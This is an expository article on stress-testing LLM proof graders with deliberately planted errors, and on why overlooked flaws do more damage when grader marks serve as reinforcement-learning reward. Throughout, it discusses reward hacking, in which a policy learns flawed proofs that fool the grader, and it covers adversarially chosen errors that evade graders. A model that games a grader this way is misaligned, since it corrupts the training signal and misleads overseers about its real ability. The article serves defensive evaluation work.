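# Stress-testing proof graders with deliberately injected errors

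## Proof graders as a source of reward

A proof grader, also called a judge or verifier, is a language model that reads a written mathematical proof and returns a verdict or a mark. Some researchers use proof graders to compare models on benchmarks. Others use them to train models to write proofs through reinforcement learning, with the grader's mark as the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, makes many attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts it so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely.

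The main danger of using a proof grader as a source of reward is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task any better. Here, the policy would produce wrong proofs that earn high marks. To find a grader's weak spots before training starts, researchers insert known errors into correct proofs and count how often the grader catches them. How useful that count is depends on what happens to the grader's mistakes once a policy trains on them.

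### Why a written proof needs a reader

Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning did not rely on a proof grader. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model on problems with known answers. A fixed rule compared the model's boxed final answer with the stored one, and nothing judged the reasoning. On AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are numbers, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

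Comparing answers can be slightly difficult because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "all real numbers except −4" and a union of two intervals. Language models now handle this well. The answer checker that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built for *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* agreed with human graders on 98.9% of solutions, and a newer one from Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, reached 99.65%.

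A model can reach a correct answer through an invalid argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read the reasoning behind correct final answers and found that only 59.5% of those from OpenAI's o3 came with a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with similar answer accuracy, lost only about 8%, so the gap depends heavily on the model. The gap can be very large on inequality problems. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% to 6.0% once the scoring covered the steps as well as the answer.

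Other problems have no final answer. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that is not a real number. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reprints the reference solution, in which the equations $r_1 b + c = 0$ and $r_2 b + c = 0$ lead to the conclusion that $b$ and $c$ are both zero. That follows only because $r_1$ and $r_2$ are different numbers. If they were equal, $b$ could be anything. A proof that never mentions this difference looks almost the same, and comparing final answers would not reveal the omission. A grader has to check whether each line follows from the lines before it.

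A computer can check a proof mechanically if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a Lean proof that compiles is correct. But most mathematicians and students write in ordinary language, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into formal languages as brittle. Formal proving has advanced a good deal since then, but Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues put the cost of some recent systems at over $50 per problem. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, expects that most proofs will continue to be graded in natural language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics.

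Human experts can grade proofs written in natural language, but far too slowly for training. It took 13 expert judges four weeks to produce the Open Proof Corpus, which contains 5,062 graded proofs. Each step of the training run described below uses 1,024 grades, so the corpus would last about five steps. Language models are fast enough, and on simple verdicts they come close to human judges. When two people judged the same proof in the corpus, they agreed 90.4% of the time, while GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set.

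Price also influences which models do the grading. Grayzel paid $0.0016 per proof for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and $0.162 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, 1,024 marks per training step would cost under $2 a step with GPT-OSS-120B and about $166 with Opus. Grayzel tested three cheap judges. Two of them, including GPT-OSS-120B, did no worse than the expensive ones on pass/fail decisions, and the third did measurably worse. But even when Grayzel accepted only proofs that all three passed, human graders had failed roughly one in seven of them.

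### Forms of grading

The simplest grader returns a binary verdict, correct or incorrect. Olympiads mark each problem from 0 to 7, and many proof graders use the same scale. Luong and colleagues use only four marks (7 for correct, 6 for almost correct, 1 for partial progress, 0 for incorrect), and Grayzel converts such marks to a binary verdict by passing any proof that scores 6 or above. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the whole.

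A finer grading scale gives more information. Ma and colleagues had different graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human markers gave a binary grader's picks an average of 2.48 points out of 7. When a grader instead scored each proof from 0 to 7, using the median of five runs, its picks averaged 4.14. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. Part of the difference between the graders is that a binary grader cannot rank two proofs that both pass.

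Graders also differ in what they receive besides the problem and the proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes a "Full" setting, in which the grader also receives a reference solution and a marking scheme, from a "Blind" setting, in which it receives neither. A marking scheme divides the seven points among the parts of the argument. For the polynomial problem, the two equations and the conclusion drawn from them are worth two points, and a proof that fails to use the fact that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ loses one point.

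This help matters most for bad proofs. Ma and colleagues found that o3, given neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, overmarked by 0.92 points on average, and by 1.7 points on proofs that experts had given 0 to 2. With both documents, the average bias almost vanished. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme, although some of that gain is agreement with one particular rubric, since the human experts had used the same scheme and accuracy fell when the grader received a different one. In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, adding a reference solution barely changed the accuracy of binary verdicts from the stronger models. Those graders got no marking scheme, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

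During training, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) grades proofs without a reference solution, partly because open problems have none. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives its training grader a marking scheme for every problem.

| Work | Marks | Extra material for the grader | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues (Open Proof Corpus) | correct / incorrect | none, or a reference solution | evaluation, selection |
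| Shao and colleagues | 0, 0.5, 1 | none | reward |
| Luong and colleagues | 0, 1, 6, 7 | reference solution and guidelines | evaluation |
| Grayzel | 0, 1, 6, 7, with a pass at 6 | reference solution | evaluation |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7 | reference solution and marking scheme | evaluation, selection |
| Qu and colleagues | 0 to 7 | marking scheme | reward |

### One training step

Qu and colleagues used a grader's marks to train a policy model with 4 billion parameters. At each training step, the policy wrote 16 proofs for each of 64 problems, and the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, gave each of the 1,024 proofs a mark from 0 to 7. Qu and colleagues chose this grader over the larger GPT-OSS-120B because it graded nearly as well and answered faster.

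The marks then go to an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each proof only with the other proofs of the same problem. If the 16 proofs have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, the advantage of proof $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Proofs with a positive advantage become more likely and proofs with a negative one less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, though Qu and colleagues did not use one.

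In this form of GRPO, every word of a proof receives the same advantage. If the grader gives a high mark to a proof with nine sound steps and one false one, the update makes the false step more likely along with the rest. Process reward models allow finer credit, because the advantage of each part of the proof then depends on the scores of the steps that follow, but this helps only if those scores are right.

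### Why an overlooked flaw costs more in training

When a binary grader passes both a flawed proof and a sound one in the same group, GRPO gives them the same advantage. For example, the grader might pass four proofs in a group of 16, three of them sound and one with a flaw that it missed. The mean reward is then 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each of the four proofs gets an advantage of 1.73.

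On a harder problem, the policy may write no sound proof, and the grader may pass only the flawed one. The flawed proof's advantage is then 3.87, more than twice as large as before, and the other 15 proofs, including any honest partial attempts, get −0.26 each. In general, if $k$ of $G$ proofs pass, each of them gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which is largest when few proofs pass. An overlooked flaw therefore does the most damage on hard problems, where the fewest correct proofs pass alongside it.

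If the flaw then spreads until all 16 proofs contain it and all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward stops reinforcing the flaw but does nothing to remove it.

Selecting problems by difficulty does not remove the danger. Qu and colleagues dropped problems on which the starting model never succeeded, but they measured difficulty with the same grader that later supplied the reward, so a problem could stay in the training set even if the grader had accepted only flawed proofs of it.

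The same mistakes are fairly harmless in a one-off evaluation. A grader that wrongly passes 20 proofs out of 1,000 inflates a model's score by two percentage points, and if it does this equally for all models, their ranking will hardly change. In training, the model is rewarded for those 20 proofs and learns to produce more like them. The grader passes those too, and the error rate measured at the start no longer applies to the proofs it is grading.

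*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reduces the problem to a toy task in which a model must use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a twelve-digit answer. The checker tests only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, so it looks faultless by that measure. But a response with the last pair right and the other ten digits wrong gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not favour doing the whole task.

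DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to reward mathematics in *DeepSeek-R1* because its researchers had seen learned reward models fall to reward hacking in large-scale training. Learned graders are harder to avoid for proofs. Shao and colleagues use a language model's mark as the reward, and they retrain the grader between rounds on the policy's newer proofs. Qu and colleagues kept a standard grader, and an expert who later read a sample of the trained model's proofs found no clear sign of hacking.

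### Four kinds of error

A planted error is a flaw that someone deliberately introduces into a correct proof. In the polynomial proof, an experimenter could delete the remark that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ. Ospanov and colleagues built a set of 48 solutions to USAMO 2025 problems in this way, aiming the flaws at particular items in the marking scheme. They planted errors so that they could control the type and severity of each one, which is impossible with mistakes that models make spontaneously. They call their errors adversarial, but "planted" is more exact because they did not select the errors for getting past a particular grader.

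A natural error is a mistake that a model or person makes while trying to write a correct proof. For example, a model might divide by $r_1 - r_2$ without considering whether it could be zero. Such errors rarely come with a warning. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, the model admitted in only 114 that it could not solve the problem.

An adversarial error is a planted error that someone chose or revised because a particular grader failed to catch it. The experimenter might try twenty ways of disguising the missing remark and keep the one that the grader accepts. Because the error was selected using that grader, another model may spot it at once.

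A policy-found error is a flaw that becomes common during training because the grader rewards it. It usually starts as a natural error in a few samples, and it can spread without anyone designing it or the policy intending to deceive. The distinction between policy-found and natural errors is not sharp, because most policies have already been trained with other rewards. The expert who read proofs for Qu and colleagues found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications in the starting model's proofs, and attributed them to its earlier training on final answers.

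Tests with planted errors measure a grader's detection rate, the share of flawed proofs whose flaw it catches, and its miss rate, the share whose flaw it misses. Neither rate means much without the false alarm rate, the share of sound proofs that the grader rejects, because a grader that rejects every proof never misses a flaw. On Grayzel's validation sample, such a grader would have agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the time.

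A high detection rate on planted errors is some evidence that a grader will resist errors the policy finds, because a grader that overlooks a missing condition when an experimenter removes it will probably overlook it when the policy leaves it out. But an average can hide differences that matter for training. Suppose a test has twenty kinds of flaw in equal numbers. One grader catches nineteen kinds every time and never catches the twentieth, while another misses one proof in twenty of every kind, at random. Both score 95%. The second grader rewards each kind of flaw only one time in twenty, but the first rewards the twentieth kind every time, if the policy ever writes it.

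## How a correct proof is damaged and the damage confirmed

To build a planted-error test, an experimenter takes a correct proof, changes something in it and confirms that the proof is no longer correct. The grader then reads the damaged proof, usually mixed in with sound ones, without knowing what changed. Choices at each step can raise or lower the detection rate even though the grader stays the same.

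### One theorem, damaged in four ways

Take the theorem that, for every positive integer $n$, if 3 divides $n^2$ then 3 divides $n$. A standard proof shows that if 3 does not divide $n$, it does not divide $n^2$ either. A number that 3 does not divide is one more or one less than a multiple of 3, so $n = 3k+1$ or $n = 3k-1$ for some integer $k$. Squaring gives

$$(3k+1)^2 = 9k^2 + 6k + 1 = 3(3k^2+2k) + 1,$$

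$$(3k-1)^2 = 9k^2 - 6k + 1 = 3(3k^2-2k) + 1.$$

Both squares have the form $3m+1$, so 3 divides neither of them.

The simplest way to damage this proof is to delete the second case, so that it no longer covers 2, 5, 8 or any other number one less than a multiple of 3. The theorem is still true and the remaining equation is correct, but the argument no longer proves the theorem. The experimenter also has to leave out the words "the other case is similar". Most mathematicians would accept a proof that included them, because the other case really is similar.

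Another edit reverses the implication. The edited proof assumes $n = 3k$, derives $n^2 = 9k^2 = 3(3k^2)$, and concludes that the theorem holds. The algebra is correct, but it shows that if 3 divides $n$ then 3 divides $n^2$, which is the converse of the theorem. A grader that only checks each line against the one before will find no error until the last sentence.

People have trouble with this too. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for this same theorem. One argument began with the right assumption, that $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, but then went on to prove the converse. Only two students rejected it at first, although seven did by the end of the interview, after repeated prompts to think again. Across all four arguments, the share of correct judgments rose from 46% to 81%.

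A false lemma does subtler damage. Suppose the experimenter replaces both cases with a one-line argument that any number $m$ that divides a product $ab$ must divide $a$ or $b$, so 3, which divides $n \times n$, must divide $n$. The lemma is false, since 4 divides $2 \times 2$ but does not divide 2. But it holds whenever $m$ is prime, so the one instance the proof uses, $m = 3$, is true. Inserting the word "prime" would repair the argument. Without it, the same reasoning would show that if 4 divides $n^2$ then 4 divides $n$, which fails for $n = 2$. One of the student arguments makes the same jump, from $nn = 3x$ to "3 divides $n$", without stating a lemma. Selden and Selden remark that filling this gap would amount to proving the theorem.

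The last edit introduces a sign error, $(3k-1)^2 = 9k^2 + 6k + 1$, which is wrong for every $k$ except 0. But the right-hand side is still one more than a multiple of 3, so the conclusion follows.

Many other kinds of damage are possible. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested a verification system on 95 damaged proofs, which they sorted into hidden premises, fabricated citations, arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. The sign slip is an arithmetic error, and the false lemma is close to a misapplied theorem. The missing case could count as a hidden premise, because the proof assumes that $n$ never has the form $3k-1$. A plain reversed implication does not clearly fit any of their categories, so a good score on those categories would be little evidence that a grader can catch one.

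### When a damaged proof counts as wrong

A reader could reasonably call the proof with the sign slip either wrong or correct. Selden and Selden observe that when two mathematicians check a proof together, they occasionally correct small errors that they agree do not affect its overall correctness, and the sign slip looks like one of these.

Grading prompts are often stricter. Under a judge prompt in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), any calculation error makes a proof "WRONG". *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) counts a real local error even if the theorem remains true or can be proved another way, so both the sign slip and the false lemma qualify. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares prompts with different standards. One accepts a proof that is logically sound and reaches the right final answer, while a stricter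 one requires a justification for every non-trivial claim and forbids the grader to fill gaps. "The other case is similar" could pass under the first prompt and fail under the second. A prompt in *ProofVerifier* (2026) even fails a solution whose answer has a simpler equivalent form, so a grader that follows it can reject a proof with no errors.

| Damage | What is wrong | Verdict if any error counts | Verdict if only errors that break the argument count |
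|---|---|---|---|
| Second case deleted | 2, 5, 8 and so on are not covered | wrong | wrong |
| Implication reversed | the argument proves another theorem | wrong | wrong |
| False lemma | the lemma fails for $m = 4$ | wrong | depends on whether the reader may supply "prime" |
| Sign slip | one equation is false | wrong | correct |

When proofs are graded from 0 to 7, damage is measured by the points lost. Ospanov and colleagues drew a random target mark for each solution and added errors until the deductions brought it down to that mark. They deducted more for damage to the foundations of a proof, because a gap there usually loses points in later steps too. A proof that loses only one point for a sign error gets 6, which is still a pass under Grayzel's threshold.

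The choice of rule can greatly change the results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write and check proofs in a small formal language. In one of its tasks, a strict program and a lenient one graded the same model-written proofs. The lenient program allowed minor slips, such as extracting the left half of "A and B" where the step needed the right half. The share of a model's proofs accepted was 19 percentage points higher on average under the lenient program, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 60% to 94%.

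Either rule works as long as the grader and the person labelling the proofs follow the same one. If the labels are strict and the grader's instructions are lenient, every harmless slip that the grader sensibly forgives counts as a miss. Shabadi and colleagues dealt with this by telling the grader to report every error, however local. For predicting what happens in training, it also seems wise to count harmless slips separately from errors that break the argument, since accepting the reversed implication rewards a proof of the wrong theorem, while forgiving the sign slip rewards only some careless algebra.

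### Making the edit

Editing by hand gives the experimenter the most control, but it is slow. Saldivar and Slivinski made 24 damaged proofs by hand and used a machine to generate their larger set of 95.

A simple program can make thousands of edits to a proof, but it cannot identify which ones make the proof wrong. For example, changing $n = 3k-1$ to $n = 3k+2$ does no damage, because both expressions describe the same numbers and $(3k+2)^2 = 3(3k^2+4k+1)+1$ still leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. But changing it to $n = 3k-2$ breaks the proof. Since $3k-2 = 3(k-1)+1$, the second case now repeats the first, and the proof no longer covers numbers such as 2, 5 and 8.

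Random edits work better in a formal language, where a program can determine which ones broke the proof. The proof-checking part of ProofGrid includes 38 proofs by an automatic theorem prover, and a program injected random errors into some of them. The other 262 came from language models and kept whatever mistakes the models had made.

A language model can inject errors into proofs written in ordinary prose. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes giving a model one line of a real proof and asking for a single change that makes the line incorrect "but still mathematically sensible". The resulting edits include replacing "closed interval" with "open interval" and "irrational" with "rational". The paper acknowledges that the data can be noisy. This is plausible because many statements about closed intervals are also true of open ones, and a model given only one line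 has no information about how the rest of the proof uses it.

Ulusan and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to damage proofs written in Lean. They chose a model over fixed rules because distinguishing a meaningful change from a syntax error takes some understanding of the proof. They avoided specialised theorem provers so that the errors would not mirror one prover's typical failures, though the errors may instead reflect the kinds of mistake Claude tends to produce when asked for one.

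Whoever makes the edit must decide what to do with the lines that follow. If the experimenter changes $3k-1$ to $3k-2$ and the next line still begins with $(3k-1)^2$, a grader can notice the mismatch without knowing any number theory. If the experimenter carries the change through, the next line becomes

$$(3k-2)^2 = 9k^2 - 12k + 4 = 3(3k^2-4k+1) + 1.$$

Now every equation is correct and both squares have the form $3m+1$. The only false statement left is that every number not divisible by 3 has the form $3k+1$ or $3k-2$, and the grader has to test that against a number such as 2.

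Shabadi and colleagues had their editing model carry each error through the proof, revising later steps to follow from it. Another model drew lessons from the editing model's attempts, and one was that internal inconsistency is "the most reliable detection signal". Tests that leave inconsistencies in place therefore probably make graders look better than they are. Carried errors also seem closer to what a grader sees in training, since a model that makes a mistake usually keeps reasoning from it. But a longer edit can introduce more accidental mistakes, and a grader might catch one of those instead of the intended error. Shabadi and colleagues allowed only one new error per proof and the changes it required.

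### Confirming the damage

Harmless edits put a floor under the miss rate that a test can measure. Suppose that a share $h$ of the supposedly damaged proofs are in fact sound. A grader with true miss rate $\mu$ and false alarm rate $\alpha$ will then appear to have a miss rate of

$$(1-h)\,\mu + h\,(1-\alpha).$$

If 5% of the edits leave the proof correct, as the change to $3k+2$ does, a perfect grader will accept those proofs and appear to miss 5% of errors. The test cannot distinguish this grader from one that really misses about 5% of errors.

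The most direct way to confirm damage is to give a number for which the text fails. Examples are $n = 2$ for the deleted case, $m = 4$ with $a = b = 2$ for the lemma, and $k = 1$ for the sign slip, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 16. Shabadi and colleagues instructed their editing model to supply a concrete witness for every flaw. Checking numbers does not work for the reversed implication, because its algebra is true for all numbers, so someone has to compare what the argument proves with what the theorem states.

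Experts can confirm any kind of damage, but they do not always agree on how serious it is. The two annotators who marked Ospanov and colleagues' hand-damaged solutions gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues also had a language model damage proofs to match target marks, criticising and revising its own work until it repeatedly approved the result. Experts audited 50 of these proofs, and their marks were within one point of the target in 83% of cases. About one target mark in six was off by two points or more, which matters little when averaging over many proofs but a lot when checking whether a grader missed a particular flaw.

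A cheaper way to confirm the damage is to use a second language model. Shabadi and colleagues give this checker the original proof, the damaged proof and an explanation of the planted error. It only has to decide whether the explanation identifies a genuine new flaw, which is much easier than finding the flaw unaided. In the main evaluation, the checker approved 392 of 400 edits by GPT-5.6-sol. The evidence that the checker was right is limited, because the researchers inspected only ten of its outputs for each of the two models they studied.

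A more awkward problem is that Shabadi and colleagues generally used the same model as editor, checker and grader. If the model treated the false lemma about divisors as true, it would discard the edit as harmless when checking, and the test would lose an error that the model would also miss when grading. The discarded edits are therefore worth reading by hand.

Proof checkers such as Lean remove the need to rely on a model's opinion. For four of their five kinds of damage, Ulusan and colleagues required the correct proof to pass Lean and the incorrect one to be readable as Lean code but fail. They then filtered out proofs with superficial errors and inspected 50 of the remaining pairs by hand.

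A proof can fail in Lean without being mathematically wrong. Ulusan and colleagues mention swapping the integers for the natural numbers as one small change. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $0 - 1$ equals 0. With $k = 0$, the left side of $(3k-1)^2 = 9k^2 - 6k + 1$ is then 0 and the right side is 1, so the equation can't be proved in Lean. A mathematician reading the same line on paper would find nothing wrong with it. Lean also checks only formal proofs, so a damaged written proof has to be translated first, and the translation may repair the damage unnoticed or add new errors.

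### Sound proofs as controls

A test also needs proofs that the grader should accept. The obvious choice is the unedited originals, and *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* scores graders on these alongside the altered versions. Saldivar and Slivinski included 6 sound proofs with their 24 hand-damaged ones and 15 with their set of 95.

If the only controls are unedited proofs, a grader could learn to spot edits by their mismatched style or notation, without understanding the mathematics. Including harmlessly edited proofs as controls makes this shortcut unreliable. For example, changing $3k-1$ to $3k+2$ is a good control for changing it to $3k-2$, because both edits alter one constant and the algebra that depends on it. A grader that rejects both versions is reacting to something other than the case missing from the $3k-2$ version.

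*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests two process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, by making harmless edits to the solutions they score. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. A model that ignored the content would also pass this test, so the paper also pairs solutions with the wrong questions. Skywork's reward then typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high. Together, the two tests show that Qwen's stability under harmless edits came partly from insensitivity to content.

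The starting proofs may have flaws. The competition solutions that Shabadi and colleagues used came from a language model and were labelled "true", but the records do not show that a human expert assigned the label. In their tests, GPT-5.6-sol often reported errors besides the planted one. It averaged 1.6 extra errors per review for the competition solutions, 16.9 for long extracts from graduate course notes, and 0.2 for a set of research manuscripts whose arguments also had Lean proofs. Nobody verified the extra reports, so they could be real errors in the sources or false alarms. Either way, a grader that reports so many other errors in the course notes would reject them even if no error had been planted.

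### Rejecting a proof and finding its flaw

It matters whether a "catch" means rejecting the proof or naming the planted flaw. ProofGrid measures both. Half of its 300 proofs for checking are correct, so guessing yes or no would score about 0.5, and GPT-4o scored 0.51. When it also had to identify the first error in each incorrect proof, its score fell to 0.23. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, so the distinction hardly matters for strong graders on short formal proofs.

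Shabadi and colleagues use the stricter definition. A separate model compares the grader's list of errors with the planted one and gives credit only for the same diagnosis or a logically equivalent one. For the deleted case, "the proof does not consider $n = 3k-1$" would count, but "the conclusion is not justified" would not, because it is a general complaint about the consequences.

The reason for a rejection matters even though the policy's reward in training depends only on the mark, because the policy can get around a rejection made for the wrong reason without fixing the error. Suppose a grader rejects the proof with the missing case because the text never states that $k$ is an integer. The policy can earn the reward next time by adding "for some integer $k$", with the case still missing. A careful test reports both the rejection rate, which describes the reward on current proofs, and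 the naming rate, which better indicates whether the grader will still withhold the reward after the proofs change.

Some systems rewrite a proof into small steps before judging it, which creates another way to miss a flaw. If the rewriting corrects the sign slip, the judge never has a chance to see it. Saldivar and Slivinski, whose system works this way, split the miss rate accordingly:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{not exposed}) + P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{judge misses} \mid \text{exposed}).$$

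A better judge reduces only the last factor. Flaws that the rewriting hides need a change to the rewriting.

### Detection, miss and false alarm rates

Suppose a test contains $D$ damaged proofs, of which the grader catches $C$, and $S$ sound proofs, of which it rejects $R$. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{C}{D}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{C}{D}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{R}{S}.$$

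When catching an error means rejecting the proof, many papers call the miss rate the false-positive rate, because the grader has wrongly given a positive verdict. Other papers treat finding an error as the positive result, so a false positive is an error reported in a correct proof. It helps to check the definition before comparing numbers.

A grader that rejects every proof has $C = D$ and $R = S$, so its detection rate and false alarm rate are both 100%. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate exposes this grader, because the difference is zero. The difference is also zero on average for a grader that rejects proofs at random, whatever proportion it rejects.

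Even when a grader has good detection and false alarm rates, many of the proofs it rewards can be flawed. Suppose a grader has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 10 of every 100 proofs a policy writes are sound. On average, the grader accepts 9.5 of the 10 sound proofs and 4.5 of the 90 flawed ones, so nearly a third of the accepted proofs are flawed. If half of the policy's proofs were sound, 5% of the accepted proofs would be flawed.

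### How much a clean result proves

A grader that misses nothing in a test can still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 95 trials, the limit is 3.1%. If all 1,024 proofs in each step of the training run described earlier were flawed, a grader with that miss rate would pass about 32 of them per step. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

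Saldivar and Slivinski report Wilson intervals, a standard type of range for a proportion. These are two-sided and slightly wider than one-sided bounds. In one of their counts, which covers answers rather than damaged proofs, all 105 were acceptable, and the interval runs from 96.5% to 100%. For no misses in 95 trials, the same method gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the miss rate.

The limits are much looser for a single kind of error. The smallest class in the set of 95 is circular reasoning, with nine proofs. A grader could catch all nine and still miss 28% of such errors in general. Small control groups have the same weakness. A grader that raises no false alarms on 15 sound proofs could still have a false alarm rate as high as 18% in general, and with 6 sound proofs the rate could be as high as 39%.

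All of these figures assume independent trials, which planted-error tests rarely have. The competition part of the GPT-5.6-sol evaluation by Shabadi and colleagues contains 600 reviews, but these are three reviews each of 200 damaged proofs, which came from only 20 original solutions. When the researchers grouped edits that made the same false step in the same proof, they found 132 distinct errors. They acknowledge that their published intervals do not adjust for this, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

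A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of edits per theorem and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same theorem. Suppose the 95 trials consist of five edits to each of 19 theorems, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is then 3, so the test is equivalent to about 32 independent trials. A perfect score is then consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9% instead of 3%. An experimenter would learn more by damaging 95 different theorems once each.

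## Detection rates on fixed sets of planted errors

In the most controlled planted-error tests, the experimenter finishes the damaged proofs before any grader reads them and does not revise them afterwards. Researchers have done this with olympiad solutions, short arguments from many subjects, Lean proofs and whole research papers. The best grader in one test caught 95% of the errors, while the best in another caught 39%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers chose the errors and what they counted as a catch.

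### Marking damaged olympiad solutions

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors by hand in a set of 48 solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025. They list 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors (such as a wrong construction or a misreading of the problem), 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Six further entries read "none", so six of the solutions probably contain no planted errors, and the other 42 average between one and two each.

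These solutions have marks from 0 to 7, so the test does not give a simple detection rate. The main result is a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). If an expert gives solution $i$ the mark $y_i$ and the grader gives it $\hat{y}_i$, then for $n$ solutions

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j (y_i - \hat{y}_j)^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the expert's mark and the grader's mark for the same solution. The denominator is the same average taken over every pairing of an expert mark with a grader mark, whichever solutions they were for. Perfect agreement gives 1. Marks unrelated to the expert's give about 0, and so does awarding 7 to every solution. Because the differences are squared, one mark that is six points off adds as much to the numerator as 36 marks that are each one point off.

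Two experts marking the same solutions reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. One guideline from educational testing treats 0.70 as acceptable for automated scoring, and no model reached it, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66 when it graded each solution 16 times and took the most common mark. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best result was 0.53.

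The next table gives averages over single grading runs. "With materials" means the grader had both documents, and the last column shows how many points it overmarked by, on average, in that setting.

| Grader | QWK with materials | QWK without | Overmarking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
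| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 0.23 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.1 |

Most of these models were too generous. They may have missed the planted errors, or noticed them and deducted too little, and it is impossible to tell which from the marks alone.

The two rows for DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ only in whether the model reasons before it gives a mark. With reasoning off, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.63 to 0.23, and its marks went from slightly harsh to two points too generous. Someone who needs a thousand marks per training step might well turn reasoning off to save money. A test with reasoning on would then be a poor guide to the grader in use.

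The extra materials helped the strongest models and hurt several of the others. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often could not follow the reference solution and responded with hallucinated claims. This is a problem for training, where cheap graders are the most attractive, because giving them a marking scheme does not necessarily improve their grading.

MABGrader, a different way of asking the model for a mark, helped more. The model first argues for each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly judges how fair each argument is, focusing on the marks that look most promising. This raised Qwen3.5-27B from 0.30 to 0.57. A simpler version that judged every mark five times reached 0.56, so nearly all of the improvement came from considering every mark. Qwen3.5-27B also went from overmarking by 1.8 points to undermarking by 1.0. In training, undermarking would withhold some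 reward from good proofs. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it would not work on open problems.

### A machine-made copy of the test

Ospanov and colleagues built a pipeline called TROJAN to produce their machine-damaged solutions. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a problem, its reference solution, the marking scheme, one hand-damaged example and a score profile, which sets how many points the damaged solution should earn on each item of the scheme. If the profile deducts one point from a three-point item, the model should introduce a small gap, such as an unchecked edge case. If it deducts all three, the model should leave out the argument or apply a theorem whose conditions do not hold.

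The same model then criticises the result and proposes a more serious error if the solution earns too many points, or a partial repair if it earns too few. The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops early after two approvals in a row. The finished set has 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. The grading tests exclude Opus 4.6 because models tend to favour their own output.

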